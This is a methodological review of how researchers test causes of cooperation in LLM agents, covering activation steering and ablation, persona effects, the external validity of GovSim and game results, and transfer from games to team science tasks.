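Assigning a safety lead comes closer to an experiment on responsibility. The manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed it to edit any file, which also gave the coder more authority and drew attention to safety. In another condition, which helps to separate these factors, every coder was told that it was personally responsible for the system's safety and should fix any problem anywhere in the program. That also emphasised safety and allowed fixes across the program, but it did not close the gap. Concentrating responsibility in one agent therefore seems to matter, although the two sets of instructions differed in other ways.

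To test discovery more directly, the researcher could randomly choose half of the single-agent runs and half of the team runs. In those runs, the software would run the finished program on the training data and show every agent how many sepsis cases the program missed. If teams then did nearly as well as single agents, failure to discover the harm would explain most of the gap. If a large gap remained, the cause would more likely be how teams respond to harm they have seen.

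### Steering and projection

Imai describes an experiment that directly changed a suspected mechanism in people. A brain region became more active when people received unfair offers, so researchers used magnetic stimulation to turn it off and observed the choices people made. Researchers can similarly change a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce.

They first need a direction, which is often the difference between a model's average activations in two conditions. Let *h* be the activations and *v* the direction, scaled to length 1. The projection *h*·*v*, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how much of *v* is present in *h*. There are three common interventions:

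- Steering adds a chosen amount *α* of the direction: *h* + *αv*.
- Ablation removes the direction: *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*.
- Clamping sets its amount to a chosen value *c*: *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* + *cv*.

For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), the projection is 3. Steering by 2 gives (5, 4), ablation gives (0, 4) and clamping to 1 gives (1, 4). The follow-up experiment in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* used ablation.

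A large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers need to compare the chosen direction with random ones of the same size. They can also check whether the altered activations look normal. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports that 94.2% of the steered values lay within three standard deviations of their usual averages. If the values followed a bell curve, about 99.7% would fall in that range, so the result is only partly reassuring. Checking each value separately also cannot detect unusual combinations of values.

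Three studies have applied these methods to cooperation or generosity: *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (Ong, Lye and colleagues, 2025).

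| Study | What the researchers changed | Comparison | Did they generate new play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* | One direction in Llama-3-8B | Random directions and newly extracted ones | No, they read the probabilities of the next move |
| Zhang and colleagues | Selected features in Llama-3.1-8B | Equally many other features | No, they read the probabilities of one-shot answers |
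| Ong and colleagues | Personality directions in Mistral-Nemo | The unsteered model, opposite directions and other traits | Yes, in ten-round games |

### A push towards the word "Cooperate"

In the cooperative-override study, three larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma without written reasoning, while Llama-3-8B cooperated about 2% of the time. To explain this difference, the researchers used a logit lens on the models, which converts the activations at each layer into provisional probabilities for the next word. In Llama-3-8B, the early and middle layers favoured defection. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95% near the end, before the final layer reduced it to 39%.

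In the base model, which had no instruction tuning, the probability of cooperation rose earlier, passing 60% by layer 13 of 32. It peaked at about 99% and did not fall back at the end. The tendency to cooperate therefore predates instruction tuning, which seems to restrain it. But a logit lens only reads activations, so this comparison does not show that the rise causes cooperation.

To test the mechanism, the researchers clamped a direction in layer 22 at the last position in the prompt. As they raised its value from −30 to +30, the probability of cooperation rose steadily from 0% to 92.5%. In a separate steering test, three random directions had only erratic effects. But when the researchers repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts, they got directions almost unrelated to the original one. Clamping these to +30 raised the probability of cooperation to at most 51%. The original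 direction can control the decision, but the extraction method does not reliably find it.

This experiment also doesn't show how the intervention would affect a full game, because the prompts contained invented histories and the game never continued. The researchers intervened only in Llama-3-8B, the model that usually defects. For the larger models they rely on the logit lens, and claim that its final readings rank the models in the same order as how much they cooperate when reasoning step by step. The published results contradict this. Llama-3-70B had the highest reading (82%) but practically never cooperated (its play was at distance 0.00 from mutual defection), while Qwen2.5-72B had a lower reading (59%) and cooperated about 15% of the time.

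The effect of the push also depends on the names of the moves. When the researchers replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", the late rise disappeared in Llama-3-8B, and the larger models cooperated only 36% to 52% of the time. The direction may therefore reflect a response to familiar words more than a general tendency to cooperate.

### Features behind generosity

Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B divide $100 in the dictator game. It gave 49.1% on average when its prompt called it generous and 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish. To compare its activations in the two conditions, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

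They then kept the "generous" prompt but replaced the values of selected features with those recorded under the "selfish" prompt. This method, called activation patching, directly estimates the indirect effect because the treatment stays the same while the mediator takes the value it would have had under the other treatment. Patching one group of up to 328 features lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, or about 38% of the gap between the prompts. Patching an equal number of other candidate features lowered it by 0.6 points. Because the researchers set the feature values, a hidden common cause cannot explain the difference.

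They also made a steering direction from these features and applied it to other games. In a trust game, the model normally sent its partner 16.4% of its money. It sent 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered away from it. Contributions in a public goods game moved in the same directions.

It is less clear that the direction represents altruism. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Steering towards generosity raised the minimum offer the model would accept, which fits a concern for fairness better than a wish to give. It also fits a tendency to answer with larger numbers, because a larger number counted as more generous or more fair in all these games. The researchers also steered the model on three numerical puzzles, and its answers barely changed. But each puzzle has a correct answer, so those answers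 may have been harder to shift. Asking the model how much it would keep would be a better test, because greater generosity would then mean a smaller number.

### Personality steering in games that continue

Ong and colleagues compared prompts that gave Mistral-Nemo "100%" or "0%" of a personality trait, derived a direction from the difference, and added it at every token the model generated. The steered agent reasoned in writing and played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas.

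The unsteered agent's median rate of cooperation with a partner that always defected was 0%. Steering the agent towards agreeableness raised the median to 44%. When two agents exchanged messages and both were steered this way, they served 60% fewer years in prison in total than unsteered agents. Full cooperation could reduce the total by at most 67%, so they must have cooperated most of the time.

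These results include the agents' reactions to earlier moves, which single-decision tests leave out. But Ong and colleagues do not report a control that steers with a random direction of the same size. Steering towards other traits is a useful comparison, though those directions also carry meaning. The steering also changed the written reasoning, in which an agreeable agent praised "kindness and harmony", so it may have affected the moves through that text as well as directly. Because the researchers added the direction themselves, the experiment does not show that a model uses it when a prompt describes an agent as agreeable.

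To test whether an agreeable persona raises cooperation through a particular direction in the model's activations, a researcher could give an agent the persona and clamp the direction, in every round, to the value it has without the persona. The partner would follow a fixed script so that its moves could not change in response to the agent's. If cooperation fell back to its level without the persona, and clamping random directions had no such effect, the persona's effect on cooperation would depend on that direction. A small drop would be harder to interpret. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that steering a model's internal beliefs had consistent but limited effects on its actions, so a direction can be part of the mechanism without accounting for most of the effect.

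## Whether an effect holds in other games, models and real tasks

Researchers may know that a persona lowers cooperation in one game, and even how, without knowing whether it would do so in another game, in another model or in a real task. An experiment has internal validity if its estimate is right for the set-up tested. *Switching Contexts* (2021) quotes Campbell and Stanley's definition of external validity, which concerns the populations, settings, treatments and measurements to which the effect generalises. Random assignment helps only with internal validity.

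### What must stay the same

Suppose a selfish persona lowers cooperation by 10 percentage points with partners that usually cooperate and by 40 with partners that usually defect. If an experiment uses equal numbers of both, the average drop is 25 points. In a setting where 90% of partners usually cooperate, it would be 13 points. Researchers can calculate this without a new experiment:

average effect in the new setting = sum over partner types of (effect with that type × share of that type in the new setting).

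The calculation is valid only if the experiment included every type of partner found in the new setting and the effect with each type is the same there. The effect may differ if something else changes, such as the payoffs or the unstated facts that a model fills in for itself. Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, treats these facts as a problem of external validity, because the effect may differ in settings where they are fixed.

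The story around a game can also affect how an AI model plays, even when the payoffs stay the same. For *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote many versions of seven one-shot tasks, including a public goods game and a trust game. The versions of each task differed only in framing and style. They fitted a simple statistical model to an AI model's choices in some versions and used it to predict its choices in another. These predictions were often less accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the new version. Step-by-step reasoning by the AI model reduced this gap on average, but not in every case.

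A treatment's effect can still carry over if a new story shifts cooperation equally with and without the treatment.

### Repeating "Cooperate or Collapse"

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing version, agents privately decide how much to catch each month, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons, but collapses if it falls below 5 tons. The agents can therefore catch 10 tons each per month indefinitely. Only the most powerful models sustained the resource, and the highest survival rate was below 54%.

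van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, reproduced the finding that larger models do better. They added Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model distilled from R1, and found that models trained for reasoning outperformed general models of similar size. *Corrupted by Reasoning* found the opposite pattern in public goods games. The results may differ because overfishing soon leaves nothing to catch. However, both results come from comparing released models.

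Model size has since become less important. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that recent small models could sustain the resource, particularly a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, so the original claim about size applies to the models available at the time.

Another replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, also tested an instruction from the original study, which warns agents that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. The researchers then added a mathematically equivalent game in which housemates must remove trash. The table gives average survival in months, from only a few runs per cell.

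| Model | Fishing | Fishing with the warning | Trash, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

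The warning added about four months on average, but this figure depends on which models are tested. Testing only the first three would have shown no effect, while testing only the next three would have shown an effect of more than ten months.

The warning also cannot lengthen survival in the trash game for eight of the 11 models, because they already survive all 12 months there. For GPT-4o-mini, an 11-month effect would drop to zero even though the mathematics of the game is the same.

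Silverio and colleagues conclude that the warning works mainly because of the number it contains, not the principle of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. If so, it should help only where someone can tell the agents how much is safe to take.

### Changing the partners and the mix of models

Recent models almost always defected in the one-shot dilemmas of Tewolde and colleagues, who then tested four ways to restore cooperation. They kept the same four games and six models and added one mechanism at a time:

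- Repetition: the same players meet again with 80% probability after each round and see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players change partners every round and see each new partner's recent history. An extended version also covers the partner's former partners.
- Mediation: players can let a third party choose for them, under a public rule that depends on who else delegates.
- Contracts: players agree on payments to one another that depend on their moves.

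The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is what players earn if all defect and 1 what they earn if all cooperate.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | Mix after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation | 0.321 | not tested |
| Extended reputation | 0.227 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can make cooperation stable among self-interested players, so their theory would not have predicted how the mechanisms rank. Repetition raised the average payoff by 0.515, but reputation, where partners change, raised it by only 0.249. They conclude that repetition helps less when co-players vary. However, the two conditions also differ in what agents see, since under reputation an agent must judge a stranger by its record with others. A condition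 with changing partners and no records would help separate these differences. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde also cautions that the experiment compared specific implementations and that others might rank differently.

The last column uses the same six models in different proportions. Starting from equal shares, the researchers simulated 1,000 steps in which models that earned more became more common. The effect of repetition then grew from 0.515 to 0.971, and the differences between repetition, mediation and contracts almost vanished, although no model had changed. In a two-player game with interchangeable roles, the average payoff is

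sum over all pairs of models *i* and *j* of *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*u*ᵢⱼ,

where *w* is a model's share of the population and *u*ᵢⱼ is what model *i* earns against model *j*. An equal mix gives each of the six models a share of one sixth, but a real platform may have quite different shares and include models that the researchers never tested. Neither column therefore gives the effect on "AI agents" in general.

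A model's results with copies of itself may also be a poor guide to how it performs in mixed groups. In the fishing game, groups of GPT-4-turbo and groups of DeepSeek-V3 both did almost perfectly. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the group survived all 12 months in every run, but when one joined four GPT-4-turbo agents, the group survived 3.7 months on average.

Researchers can define the population of games they want to generalise to. *General Social Agents* (2025) combines a list of game features in every possible way to get 883,320 games, so a random sample supports a claim about the whole set. A similar list of AI agents would be harder to draw up and would soon be out of date.

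### From games to scientific work

Games are much cheaper to run than real tasks, so it would be useful if they predicted how well agents work together. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested this with 41 open-weight models. Each model's average choices in six games formed its "cooperative profile". Four teams of two or three agents running on the same model then analysed a dataset and wrote a report, with a shared token budget. Another language model scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

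Kumar and colleagues controlled for three benchmark scores, model size, thinking variants and task conditions such as the budget and team size. The table shows how much each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes with a one-standard-deviation increase in a behaviour. It leaves out the sixth game, where the associations were small.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
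| Withdrawals in the O-Ring game | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Effort in the weakest-link game | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contributions to the group in a public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Extraction from a common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Extraction when players can punish | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |

Models that contributed more in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports, so these results do not mean that more cooperative models simply do better work. Only O-Ring withdrawals are associated with all three scores in the same direction, and withdrawing less is not always cooperative in that game. Players take units from a shared pool to do their part of a joint project, which, by the published formula, succeeds if everyone withdraws 6 units and fails if everyone withdraws 5.

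The two largest coefficients, +0.651 and −0.520, are probably this large because models that extract a lot without punishment also extract a lot with it. Each coefficient estimates how quality changes when one of these two extraction levels rises and the other stays fixed, which may rarely happen. If both rise by one standard deviation, predicted quality changes by only 0.13.

The published intervals are probably also too narrow. Kumar and colleagues analysed 3,473 combinations of model and task condition, but there are only 41 profiles, and the regression does not account for other features that a model's results share. With about 85 conditions per model, a remaining correlation of 0.1 between a model's results would make the intervals about three times too narrow. The link between O-Ring withdrawals and completeness would still hold after correcting for this, but the link between weakest-link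 effort and accuracy would not.

Even a precise association would not show that changing a model's profile changes its teams' results. Kumar and colleagues call their finding a predictive association and name general capability as a possible confounder. Their benchmark scores control for only part of it. For example, a model that keeps track of complicated rules may play the games well and also finish more reports. Here is an invented example in which an instruction changes play but not work:

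| Model | Cooperation in the game, without → with instruction | Reports finished, without → with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% → 50% | 40% → 40% |
| B | 40% → 70% | 55% → 55% |
| C | 60% → 90% | 70% → 70% |

Across models A, B and C without the instruction, the share of finished reports rises by exactly 15 points for every 20-point rise in game cooperation. Adding the instruction raises cooperation by 30 points but has no effect on finished reports, although the pattern across models would predict a 22.5-point rise. The game is still useful for choosing between the three models.

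### The same intervention in two settings

Kumar and colleagues tried one kind of intervention in both the games and the science task, a "theory of mind" prompt, which encourages agents to think about what others believe and intend. In the games, it moved play closer to the best collective outcome by 0.035, on a scale where 0 is that outcome and 1 is self-interested play. In the science task, it raised completeness by 0.023 but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. They did not measure cooperation during the science task, so the prompt may have improved completeness without increasing cooperation.

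*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect when a fine-tuned model was moved from one simulation to another. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on cooperative arguments from the Red-Black Game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma between teams that discuss and vote. Adding one trained agent to four ordinary teammates raised the team's cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2% in stories not used in training. The researchers then used the model in Sugarscape, where 100 agents need to trade two resources to survive. All agents received a prompt that encouraged exploitation. Trained agents completed trades in 91.5% of their interactions, compared with 21.6% for untrained ones.

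In Sugarscape, however, all 100 agents in the treated population had the trained weights. The result suggests that something the model learned carried over, but it doesn't show that a single trained agent can persuade the others. The training may also have made the model better at negotiating. Training a copy on equally skilled but uncooperative arguments would test this. Hsing and colleagues appear to have compared only one population of each kind, which amounts to two independent observations.

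Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Avalon-M1* about transfer in the opposite direction, from work tasks to social dilemmas. They trained a model in organisations of up to nine agents that all received the same reward for the group's work. The organisations' average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. In separate collective-action experiments, cooperation did not improve uniformly and varied with incentives and enforcement. One possible reason is that agents with a shared reward have nothing to gain from free-riding, so they get little practice at resisting it.

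### A direct test of transfer

A stronger test would randomly assign one intervention in both a game and a work task, using the same models. For example, the researcher could tell the treated agents to care about the whole group's result and give the control agents a placebo text of the same length. The game could be a four-player public goods game. In the work task, four agents could share a token budget while each writes one part of a data analysis and is scored on that part. This task is also a social dilemma, because an agent could improve its score by using tokens that the others need.

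The work task needs separate measures of cooperation and performance. *COOP²* (2026) also measures the two separately when it evaluates agent teams. Cooperation could be the share of the budget that an agent leaves for others or spends on checking their parts, and performance could be the accuracy of the whole analysis. If the instruction raised cooperation but not accuracy, its effect on cooperation would have carried over to the work task, but the extra cooperation would not have helped the team. If accuracy rose but cooperation did not change, the instruction might have just made agents more careful.

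An intermediate version would help show why an effect found in a public goods game fails to transfer to a real data analysis task. It would keep the game's payoffs but describe the contributions as tokens for a data analysis, without real work. If the effect disappeared in this version, the new description would be responsible. If it disappeared only when agents did the analysis, the demands of the work would be a more likely cause.

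To compare the two effects across models, let *g*ᵢ be the instruction's effect on cooperation in the game for model *i*, and *w*ᵢ its effect on cooperation at work. The researcher would then fit

*w*ᵢ = *a* + *b* × *g*ᵢ + error.

If *b* is clearly positive, models that respond more in the game also tend to respond more at work. If *b* is near zero, a model's response in the game does not predict its response at work, even if the instruction helps there on average.

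Noise in the game results pulls the estimate of *b* towards zero. With 100 runs per condition and cooperation near 50%, each *g*ᵢ has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the true effects vary between models with a standard deviation of 15 points, the estimate of *b* will be about 18% too small on average. The researcher can correct for this. The study should include at least 20 models, following Lin's advice on the number of groups. They should come from many developers, because models from the same family may respond alike.
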